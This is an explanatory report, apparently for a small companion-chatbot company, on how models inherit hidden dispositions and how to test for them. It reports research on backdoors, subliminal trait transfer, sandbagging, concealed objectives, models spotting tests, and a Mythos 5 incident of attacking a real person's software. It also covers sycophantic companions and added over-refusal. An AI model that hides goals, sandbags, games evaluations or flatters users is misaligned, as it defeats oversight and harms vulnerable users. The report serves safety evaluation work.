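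*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) reports a later test of the smaller, 70-billion-parameter R1 1776. The model showed little sign of the censorship at full precision, but after quantisation, which stores the weights as coarser numbers to save memory, it again refused subjects that are sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Perplexity's training may have suppressed the old behaviour with weight changes too small to survive the rounding, but the result doesn't establish that. A company with Lowtide's budget would quite likely run a quantised copy, so it would need to test that copy rather than rely on results for the original.

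Other groups have had some success finding and removing the weights most closely tied to the censorship. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes models that answered political questions after this change and kept most of their abilities. All these repairs began with a known fault. Perplexity could list 300 topics because China's censorship is well known, but Lowtide has no such list of the other dispositions its model has inherited.

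### Safeguards that weaken during harmless training

A company can also lose dispositions it wanted to keep. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 0.3% of dangerous requests before the fine-tuning and 16.1% after it. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Later researchers suggested that this may happen because safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, so a little training on being helpful can replace the opening of a refusal with the opening of an answer.

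Those are old models, and the researchers did the fine-tuning themselves. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had fine-tuned and published. They compared eight models in the Llama-3.2-1B family with Meta's own instruction-trained version, on a scale where a higher score means safer answers. The eight scored 4.9 points lower on average, but one of them was the base model, which had never received the safety training. The other seven scored 3.1 points lower on average.

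Results also varied widely around the average. Two models trained to call software functions lost 1.1 and 5.7 points, and one trained to write code lost 3.1. Another model, Aegis-SFT-DPO, lost 14.2, while Vikhr-Instruct gained 6.2. The set included a model deliberately altered to stop it refusing. In a smaller group built on Qwen3-1.7B, safety didn't fall on average, and the main damage was that the models refused harmless requests more often. Harmless training therefore doesn't weaken safeguards by a fixed amount, and Lowtide can't assume that a popular fine-tune is as safe as the model named on its label.

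Han and Takahashi also offer a repair, a small add-on to the weights. They build it from a direction in the original model that separates safe from unsafe responses, which they find much as researchers find a persona vector. The same add-on works for many models with the same parent, and it raised safety in the Llama group by about 8.5 points. In the Qwen group, safety gains came with larger losses elsewhere, such as more refusals of harmless requests. The models in the main comparison have only one to two billion parameters, so the numbers may not carry over to the larger models that run most companions.

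### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can create dispositions that neither the original model nor the training examples displayed. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The resulting model also gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. On eight questions chosen to bring out such answers, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

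Control models trained on secure code did not become hostile, and neither did those trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a security class. So the faulty code alone wasn't enough, and the apparent intention behind it mattered. This fits Marks and colleagues' idea that training selects a character. In a further variant, the hostility appeared only when the prompt contained a particular marker, so a tester who didn't include the marker would have seen a normal model.

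Lowtide is unlikely to train Moss on sabotage, but companies that sell role-play do train models on jealous lovers, bullies and villains. The security-class result gives some hope that a clear fictional frame limits the damage, although code written for teaching is very different from months of conversation with a manipulative fictional boyfriend.

### Training a model to be warm

Training for warmth is the fine-tuning that comes closest to Lowtide's plan. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested it in *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic*. They took about 1,600 real conversations between people and chatbots and had a model rewrite the chatbot's replies to sound warmer while keeping their content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: two Llama models, Mistral Small, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen and GPT-4o.

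The researchers gave the original and warm versions questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, all with checkable answers. The warm versions' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and about 11 points when the user stated a false belief, because the warm versions agreed with the mistake more often.

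The researchers also trained models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, to check whether any fine-tuning would have increased errors. Those models made about as many errors as the originals, or fewer. The warm models scored close to the originals on general knowledge, mathematics and refusing dangerous requests, so a company running only standard tests would probably have missed the problem. Asking for warmth in a system prompt had the same effect, but it was weaker and less consistent.

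The rewriting instructions asked for validating language, so the training may have directly taught the models some of this agreement. The questions were also short and factual, and the models are now more than a year old. Even so, Moss would encounter every evening the same conditions that made things worse. If a sad user tells him that she can safely stop taking her heart tablets, a warmer Moss may be more likely to agree, even though his sample conversations never mention medicine.

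### How number sequences can carry a preference

Instead of writing two thousand conversations by hand, Lowtide could ask a model to write them and then remove any bad ones, but some of the model's traits can pass through such a filter. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a model's preference for owls.

The researchers made a teacher by telling a model, in a system prompt, that it loved owls. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers, producing text such as "285, 574, 384". A filter removed any output that was not a plain list of numbers in the required format. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, without the owl prompt, on the remaining lists. Finally, they asked this student about its favourite animal in many ways.

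Students in the GPT-4.1 experiments named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release for the version published in *Nature*. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning. In another experiment, the student of a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers even though the filter also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

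Cloud and colleagues read many examples from the data themselves and had language models search it for signs of the traits, but neither approach reliably found any. They conclude that the signal lies in statistical patterns with no meaning to a reader, so removing suspicious content may not remove the signal.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the result but found it uneven. After training on numbers from a neutral teacher, a Qwen model named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of answers. After numbers from a teacher prompted to love him, it did so in about 78%. But the same model became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that loved them. Chess moves carried preferences more weakly than numbers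 did, and the European model Ministral 8B picked up almost nothing from either.

Flattery would matter more to Lowtide than a preference for owls, but the evidence on it is thin. *Subliminal Corruption* (Vir and Bhatnagar, 2025) reports that a GPT-2 student gave sycophantic answers in about 94% of tests after training on only 250 number sequences from a sycophantic teacher. But GPT-2 is a very small model from 2019, and the automatic judge measured only how closely answers resembled reference sentences. The finding needs to be repeated on a modern model with a better test.

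### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, training a student to imitate its teacher must make the student more like the teacher. A model with two weights shows why. The teacher and student start with identical weights, and training the teacher to love owls raises its first weight by 0.1 and lowers its second by 0.1.

For an input unrelated to owls, the model's output might be three times the first weight plus the second. The teacher's output would then be higher than the student's by 3 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.2. To close this gap, the training procedure increases each of the student's weights in proportion to its influence on the output, for example by 0.06 and 0.02. This moves the second weight away from the teacher's, but the overall distance between the two models' weights still falls from 0.141 to 0.126.

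To see that this always happens, multiply the student's change in each weight by the teacher's change in the same weight and add the results:

(0.06 × 0.1) + (0.02 × −0.1) = 0.004

For small steps, this sum equals the square of the output gap times the step size, here 0.2² × 0.1. A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input. It stays where it is only if both models give the same output for that input. Because the teacher's change increased its preference for owls, a small move in roughly the same direction increases the student's preference too.

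The proof assumes that the two models start from the same weights, that the teacher's weights have changed only a little since then, and that the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs. If the student had started from different weights, its outputs would depend on them in a different way, and matching the teacher's outputs could move the student's weights in any direction. The theorem doesn't establish how strongly a trait will transfer, or that every trait will.

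Real training takes thousands of steps. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) studied the effect of many training steps in a small image classifier. They trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits, with three extra outputs that had no role in the task. A student with the same initial weights as the teacher learned only to copy those three outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits, compared with about 10% for guessing.

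On 78% of the training steps, copying the extra outputs also pushed the student very slightly towards recognising digits. When the researchers removed this push from each step, the student copied its teacher just as well but recognised digits no better than chance. In this case at least, a tiny push repeated over many steps explains the transfer.

### Does the student need the same base model?

At first, dispositions seemed to pass from a teacher model to a student only when the two shared a starting point. Cloud and colleagues found that training on numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 one. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for three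 animals did not transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared starting point is necessary.

It helped greatly but was not required. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used families of small models that differed in their starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. The table shows the number-sequence results. A run counts as clear transfer if the student's preference for the target animal exceeded every control student's. The last column gives the median rise in the probability of that animal among the clear-transfer runs.

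| Teacher and student | Runs with clear transfer | Typical rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

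The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often needed such long training that the students' language got worse, which a company would notice. Most of these models have only 160 million parameters, and nobody had trained them to chat. In another kind of distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next word. With this method, the advantage of a shared base was no longer consistent, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs.

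In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested something closer to what companies do. They made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the other to accept a risk of harm to people when that helped it meet a business goal. They had both versions answer the same science and technology questions, kept only the correct answers, and trained smaller models on one set or the other. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 59% of test scenarios after training on the more cautious version's answers and in 31% after training on the other version's. For IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 52% and 28%.

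The effect was weaker with a Mistral teacher, and with that teacher the Granite students hardly differed. Where the effect did occur, the usual precautions would not have caught it, because the answers were correct and contained nothing about safety, and tests of whether the students refused dangerous requests showed no consistent difference. Training without about 2% of the words and word fragments in the answers, at points where the two teachers would have continued differently, cut the gap by 29% in the Qwen student and 59% in the Granite student.

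### Which ordinary practices carry the risk

Writing a system prompt involves no training, so subliminal learning can't occur. If Lowtide fine-tunes the model, its exposure depends on who or what wrote the training examples.

| Who writes Moss's sample conversations | Same starting weights as the student? | What could come with them |
|---|---|---|
| Lowtide's staff | No teacher model | Only the effects of the conversations themselves, such as those of warmth |
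| The same model, prompted to play Moss | Yes | Traits from the prompt, even after filtering |
| A hobbyist's fine-tune of the same model | Yes | Traits that the hobbyist's training added |
| A larger model from the same family | Usually not | Weaker transfer, though Tang and Yen found large shifts in some pairs |
| Another company's model | Usually not | The same, and anything openly present in the text, such as censorship |

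The case in the second row is probably the most common for a small company, and it matches the owl experiment almost exactly. Suppose Lowtide's prompt for generating conversations describes Moss as devoted to the user, and Lowtide then deletes every conversation in which he sounds clingy. The student could still become clingy, because a model with that instruction wrote the remaining conversations. A teacher with no special prompt is less of a worry, because a student mainly picks up the ways its teacher differs from it. Students of teachers without a special prompt behaved much like the original model.

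The last two rows include the word "usually" because a model's ancestry can't be determined from its name. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o looked like separate products but have a common origin, which may also be why the Google and Writer models make nearly identical errors. A developer can also make a small model by cutting down a larger one, and the two may then have more in common than their sizes suggest.

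Lowtide could ask a second model to rewrite the conversations, but Tang and Yen found that rewriting preserved the first teacher's influence and could add the rewriter's own. Further training on preferences between answers made their student models more cautious but did not remove the difference between them. Most existing prevention methods require the company to know which trait it is trying to keep out, according to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026). Having people write the examples avoids the problem. Lowtide's five staff would need about a month at twenty conversations a day each. If they wrote Moss as kindly as they imagine him, they would still have to check whether he had become too agreeable.

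## What can a small company find out by testing?

Before customers use Moss, Lowtide's five staff could spend a couple of weeks trying to make him misbehave. That would teach them a lot about his common habits, much less about rare ones, and almost nothing about a backdoor whose trigger they don't know. Specialists with more access to the model can do better, but not always.

### A test plan for five people

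Lowtide should write down how Moss ought to respond before anyone reads his replies, because it is easy to read a transcript and decide that the answer was reasonable. "Moss is supportive" is too vague, since almost any reply would meet it. A better expectation is "If a user says she has stopped seeing her friends, Moss encourages her to contact one, and never suggests that his company is enough." Two people could read the same transcript separately and agree on whether he did that. Thirty such sentences would cover most of what Lowtide worries about, including flattery, medicine, money, and what Moss does when a user wants to stop talking.

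Some tests already exist. *Updates on AISI's work*, the blog of the British government's AI Security Institute, describes RealityTest, which checks whether a system admits to being an AI when asked in the ways real users ask, in five languages. The blog also reports that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic the answer is, so Lowtide should test Moss on each situation with several wordings.

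Lowtide then runs every situation twice, once on the bare model and once with Moss's system prompt. ANIMASK made a similar comparison by removing a character's card. Suppose a user says she can safely stop taking her heart tablets. If both the bare model and Moss agree with her, the habit of agreeing probably comes from the model, and another supplier's model might not have it. If only Moss agrees, the prompt is probably the cause, and Lowtide can rewrite it the same afternoon. Lowtide also needs to test the finished app, with memory and filters switched on, because that is what users get.

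The conversations have to be long, since most failures in CompanionSafe came after the companion's first reply. Moss's users stay for an hour, so sixty exchanges would be realistic. Some tests should continue over several simulated evenings. The simulated users should include people who are bereaved, drinking heavily or convinced of something false. They should also include cheerful people with nothing wrong, because recommending a helpline whenever someone mentions being tired is also a failure.

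Finally, Lowtide should test at least two candidate models in the same situations. A judge model can score the transcripts, but staff need to score a random sample themselves, without knowing which model produced each transcript, to find out how often the judge is wrong.

### What two researchers found in Replika

Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, carried out much of such a plan on a product they had no special access to. They created nine simulated users with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, an eating disorder or an "incel" identity. A clinical psychologist chose the most plausible descriptions, and the simulated users then all scored in the severe or clinical range on standard questionnaires. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the users, partly because it didn't interrupt the role-play with safety refusals.

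Replika offers researchers no programming interface, so a script typed the messages into the website. Each user first chatted with its Replika boyfriend or girlfriend about family, work and hobbies, because a companion may treat a new account differently. It then went through four scenarios specific to its condition and five that every user shared. A second model checked each message before sending and asked for a rewrite if it was out of character. The researchers collected 1,674 exchanges, each consisting of a user's message and Replika's reply. GPT-5 labelled 15.2% of the replies as harmful. (The breakdown by type of user adds up to about 14%.)

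| Scenario | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Eating disorder: making up for having eaten | 62.5% |
| PTSD: drink or drugs as a way of coping | 56.2% |
| All users: risky sexual role-play | 48.6% |
| Depression: withdrawing from other people | 46.9% |
| Incel: violent fantasy | 31.2% |
| Depression: active suicidal thoughts | 0% |
| Anxiety: all four specific scenarios | 0% |

A company that tested Replika only with actively suicidal users would have passed it. But Replika did badly with depressed users who were only pulling away from people, and told one such user, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." Nearly 91% of its replies were supportive or mirrored the user. That is usually harmless, but when a user announced an intention to do something dangerous, 71.8% of the supportive replies were harmful. This is the study's most useful result for Lowtide, because Lowtide sells warmth.

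The percentages for single scenarios are less reliable than they look. Nine users with nine scenarios each make only 81 conversations, and the published figures are consistent with about 16 exchanges in each. The 62.5% would then be 20 harmful replies out of 32, from two conversations. Once a companion has endorsed a plan to skip meals, it will probably endorse it again in the next reply, so the 32 replies aren't independent evidence.

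The labelling is also hard to assess. Juneja and Lomidze labelled 250 exchanges by hand, and GPT-5's labels matched theirs on 86.8%. If about 15% of replies are harmful, a labeller that called every reply harmless would be right about 85% of the time. So Lowtide should measure what share of the harmful replies its judge catches, and how many harmless ones it flags.

The same tests on Character.AI gave a harmful rate of 35.7%. Outsiders could not remove the persona from either product, so the study can't separate the model's contribution from the company's. Lowtide wrote its own prompt, so it can remove the persona and measure the two separately.

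### How much a clean result proves

Suppose Moss gets through 300 test conversations without a failure. If his true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent conversations all being clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to e^(−*np*). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, *np* is about 3 and the bound is about 3/*n*. The results below assume that Moss has 20,000 conversations a day.

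| Clean test conversations | Failure rate still possible | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 600 |
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 |

Even these bounds are optimistic, because they assume that the judge catches every failure and that the test conversations are a random sample of the real ones. If the judge catches only two-thirds of failures, 300 clean conversations are consistent with a failure rate as high as 1.5%. If Lowtide runs ten scenarios thirty times each, it learns a lot about those ten scenarios but little about any others.

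Testing is far less likely to find rare triggers. If one prompt in a million sets off a behaviour, 300 random test prompts have about a 0.03% chance of including it. Testing with 300 conversations of sixty messages each raises the chance to only 1.8%. Moss's users would send 1.2 million messages a day in 20,000 such conversations, and would set off the behaviour about once a day.

Detecting a small difference between two models also takes many conversations. If one model fails in 6 of 300 conversations and the other in 12 of 300, the 95% confidence interval for the second model's failure rate relative to the first's runs from 0.7 percentage points lower to 4.7 points higher. The second model may therefore be no worse than the first. Lowtide would need about 1,100 conversations per model to have an 80% chance of telling a 2% failure rate from a 4% one. Differences between models can be much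 larger, and 50 conversations with each would be enough to tell the best model in CompanionSafe from the worst. UK AISI offers a free tool, optstop, that keeps testing where the results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

### Letting one model test another

Lowtide can automate these conversations with Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. An auditor model works from a short written scenario, called a seed, and plays the user and anything else in the scenario. The target is the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcript. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two different auditors each ran 181 seeds on each target, and three judges scored all 362 transcripts for that target. Anthropic handed the tool to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit, in May 2026 (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026).

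The standard seeds lean towards high-stakes sabotage, which is not the most likely problem with Moss. But Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* explains how users can write their own seeds and scoring rules in plain text, so Lowtide could turn its thirty expectations into thirty seeds.

Suppliers charge for models by the token (a word fragment). Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* reports that the auditor model usually uses the most tokens because it rereads the whole conversation at every turn. If each exchange adds 300 tokens, the auditor reads 300 × (1 + 2 + … + 60), or 549,000 tokens, over sixty exchanges, and about 165 million over 300 such conversations. At an assumed price of $3 per million, that is about $500. The target model rereads much of the same text, so the full run might cost about $1,000. Doubling the length of the conversations would roughly quadruple the bill. Staff time probably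 matters more, since carefully reading thirty of those conversations would take one person most of a week.

A lighter tool, SimpleAudit, uses about 1.7 times fewer tokens per run than Petri, according to its documentation, *Lightweight AI Safety Auditing Framework*. The two projects give conflicting advice about how strong the auditor should be. Meridian Labs recommends a strong one and lists a weak auditor as the most common reason for a disappointing audit. SimpleAudit's developers warn that an auditor much stronger than the target can push even safe models to the bottom of the scale, hiding the differences between them. Both may be right, so Lowtide could use a strong auditor to look for faults in Moss and a more evenly matched one to choose between suppliers. SimpleAudit's developers also advise reporting the uncertainty in the scores and which auditor and judge were used, and they describe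 a Norwegian public-sector purchase in which the choice was between two models, Borealis and Gemma 3.

### What specialists have managed to find

Lowtide's plan starts from a list of things to look for, which an audit for unknown dispositions doesn't have. Researchers measure how well such an audit works by hiding something in a model and asking other people to find it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, describes the best-known of these games. The researchers trained a model to pursue high scores from the systems that grade models in training, and to conceal that it did so. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. A fourth team could only send the model messages, and it failed. Four teams are too few to show which kind of access made the difference, but when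 Lowtide rents a model, it has the same access as the fourth team.

In a later game, the auditors lost despite having the weights. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models that hide their abilities during tests. A "red team" prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The other three hid no abilities but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. The "blue team" of three or four people spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations. It missed one of the two models that hid abilities and wrongly flagged all three that didn't, so it classified only one of the five correctly.

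The blue team then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and got two of five right, which is still worse than tossing a coin. Training on a single correct answer to a test question looked promising because it restored the cheating models' full abilities. But it sometimes improved honest models too, so it was better at removing the problem than at detecting it. The red team was trying hard to win, so accidental dispositions may be easier to find. Still, the two correct answers took 240 person-hours, which is six working days for Lowtide's entire staff.

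Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human auditors with a model so that they could repeat the game thousands of times. They made 56 models by training copies of Llama 3.3 70B with four combinations of methods. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours and was trained not to admit it. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers used a generous standard, counting an audit as a success if any guess was right.

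| What the auditor could use | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat and system prompts | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus results from Petri's standard seeds | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus adjusting activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

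The helpers work by taking the model out of its usual role. A model that has learned not to admit a behaviour as an assistant may still reveal it when writing the user's messages. One of the 14 behaviours was to praise everything that Anthropic's researchers wrote while treating other people normally. Ordinary chat rarely revealed it. When the auditor had models with this behaviour write user messages, they invented users who worked at Anthropic. The auditor found the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs on two of these models.

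Success also depended on how the researchers had hidden the behaviour. Across all the tools, auditors succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest. The hardest group had learned the behaviour from example conversations, as a hobbyist's role-play model would, and had received the stronger of two kinds of training not to confess it.

Some of the detailed results are encouraging for Lowtide. Auditors reliably found flattery and attempts to make the user emotionally attached through ordinary chat alone, because those habits appear in everyday replies. Deference to users who are wrong was harder to find. Auditors caught it in 17 of 64 runs with ordinary chat, and in 41 with Petri's longer conversations. Lowtide would therefore easily notice Moss's compliments, but might need a dedicated test to catch his agreement about the heart tablets. Sheshadri and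 colleagues caution that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise diffusely, as the goblins did. But Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when they used it, and a stronger auditor would probably do better.

### What the weights add

In AuditBench, tools for looking inside the model helped little. On average, five such tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models and lowered it slightly on those with the stronger training against confessing. The prompting helpers in the table did better, even on the easiest models.

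A rented model is still harder to audit than a downloaded one. Sheshadri and colleagues class the helpers as "black-box" because they involve only text, but many commercial interfaces don't let customers remove the chat format or write the start of a reply. Suppliers also commonly show only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. Customers can't always tell whether a refusal came from the model itself or from a filter in front of it.

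With a downloaded model, Lowtide could use all the helpers and try the training test from the sandbagging game. It could also compare a fine-tuned model with its parent. Sheshadri and colleagues describe work by Minder and colleagues (2025), who had a model compare activations before and after fine-tuning to infer what the fine-tuning was about. This was much more accurate than questioning the fine-tuned model. Lowtide would need both sets of weights, and would probably have to hire someone who knows how to read them.

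### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that the model treats the test like a real conversation. In July 2026, during a hacking exercise at UK AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real person's software project after concluding that he was a simulated part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (October 2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident without internet access. They stopped just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its progress to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real outsider. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

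With about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples after the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Five of the six other models compared also often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would do harm. Lowtide therefore has to test how Moss responds to a lonely user, and should never count his answer to "Would you encourage a lonely user to depend on you?" as a test result.

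The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and the newer Opus 5.5 in none. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer Anthropic models became safer or better at spotting the test, because those models mentioned far more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test of their alignment. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, attacked in 32% of runs but stated in 89% that its tools' results were fabricated, so it might behave better when it believes the consequences are real.

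These were hacking exercises, and the researchers offer no evidence about other settings. A companion may have less reason to suspect a test, or it may easily spot a simulated user who describes her despair in tidy paragraphs. After each test, Lowtide could ask a copy of the model what it thinks the conversation was for. When asked, Mythos 5 identified the exercises as at least partly alignment tests 45% of the time, though it had raised the idea unprompted in only 2% of runs. Some of that gap may come from the question, which invites suspicion.

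More realistic tests make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. Anthropic rewrote Petri's seeds and added a filter for implausible messages, and together these changes reduced how often Claude models showed awareness of being tested, with a median drop of 47.3%. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and code. Their score for how well the transcripts passed as real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, though most were still distinguishable. Lowtide could build its tests from Moss's real prompt and, if users agree, their conversations. It could also score a sample of real conversations with the same judge it uses for the tests. If Moss fails noticeably more often with customers than with comparable simulated users, the tests are too easy to pass or too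 easy to recognize as tests.

### Which methods find which dispositions

Whether a tester finds a disposition depends on how often the behaviour appears and whether the test includes the conditions that bring it out. This is true whether the upstream developer has kept quiet about the disposition or never noticed it.

| Method | Undisclosed or undiscovered | Conditional | Planted backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
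| Lowtide's own test plan | Common habits on its list | Yes, if Moss or his users supply the condition | Only by luck |
| Petri with Lowtide's seeds | The same, over many more conversations | More conditions, if someone thinks of them | Only by luck |
| Specialist audit through an interface | Some habits on nobody's list | Sometimes | Unlikely |
| Specialist audit with the weights | Somewhat more | More often, using the AuditBench helpers | Sometimes, especially with the parent model for comparison |
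| Specialist audit with the training data too | Best chance, including the cause | Best chance | Possible, if the planted examples are in the data |

Lowtide's one advantage over any specialist is that it knows Moss. If a retired lighthouse keeper brings out something odd in the model after forty minutes, Lowtide's own tests are the most likely to catch it. The hobbyist's gambling backdoor may be harder to find. Lowtide could compare the role-play model with its parent model and look for traces of gambling, but a few dozen planted examples among thousands of harmless ones might leave too faint a trace to notice.

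## How does a deployer know which model it is running and when it has changed?

A passed test applies only to the system that produced the replies that day: the weights, Moss's prompt, the supplier's filters and the software running the model. If Lowtide tests Moss in March and one of these parts changes in June, the March result applies to a product Lowtide no longer sells. Sometimes the deployer makes the change itself, as one toy maker did when it switched models, but often someone else does.

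### What can change behind a model's name

A pinned version is a model name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, that always refers to the same weights. An alias is a name that the supplier can reassign to a newer model. The two can look alike. In Anthropic's documentation, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest dated version of that model, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is pinned, and Anthropic says it does not update the weights or configuration behind it. An alias can also refer to different models on different platforms. In Anthropic's coding tool, "opus" refers to Opus 5.5 on Google Cloud and Opus 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry.

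| What happens | Does the deployer normally hear about it? |
|---|---|
| A pinned version stays in service | There is nothing to report until the supplier retires it |
| An alias moves to a newer model | Only through the general announcement of the new model |
| The supplier changes a filter or hidden instruction around the same weights | Often not |
| A host serves a compressed copy | Sometimes, in the host's description of the service |
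| The supplier retires the model | Yes, with a deadline |

Changes to the system prompt or filters around a model are easy to overlook when the model itself stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update. OpenAI's published notice periods apply to retiring models, not to changing the filters around them.

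Compression can bring back a disposition that someone has trained out, as quantisation did with the censorship in R1 1776. A host that discloses its compression may still not have told customers enough, because, as the programmer Simon Willison points out, the degree of compression doesn't always predict how well a hosted model performs. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a tool that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, has released for checking whether a host runs them correctly. If Lowtide runs a downloaded model itself, the file changes only when someone replaces it, and signed files and provenance records can help to detect the replacement.

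Providers announce a model's retirement more clearly than other changes, but sometimes with less notice than customers expect. OpenAI lists two dated versions of GPT-4o with a notice date of 14 October 2026 and a shutdown date of 14 January 2027, which gives customers three months instead of the usual six.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail a model change that went wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company moved ChatGPT to a new version of GPT-4o. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

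The new version combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve updates measured flattery. The new version did well on the standard behaviour tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. People tend to approve of flattery, so a trial that measures approval is a poor way to catch it. Lowtide would make the same mistake if it judged a new model by how long people chatted with Moss.

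OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat personality faults as a reason to block a launch. It also said it might let volunteers try some updates early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, so it promised to announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations. These reforms did not prevent the model's goblin mentions six months later, presumably because nobody had thought to count them.

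The promises were about ChatGPT. A company using a dated snapshot of GPT-4o through the API should not have received the April update, which is a strong argument for pinning.

### Losing a familiar model

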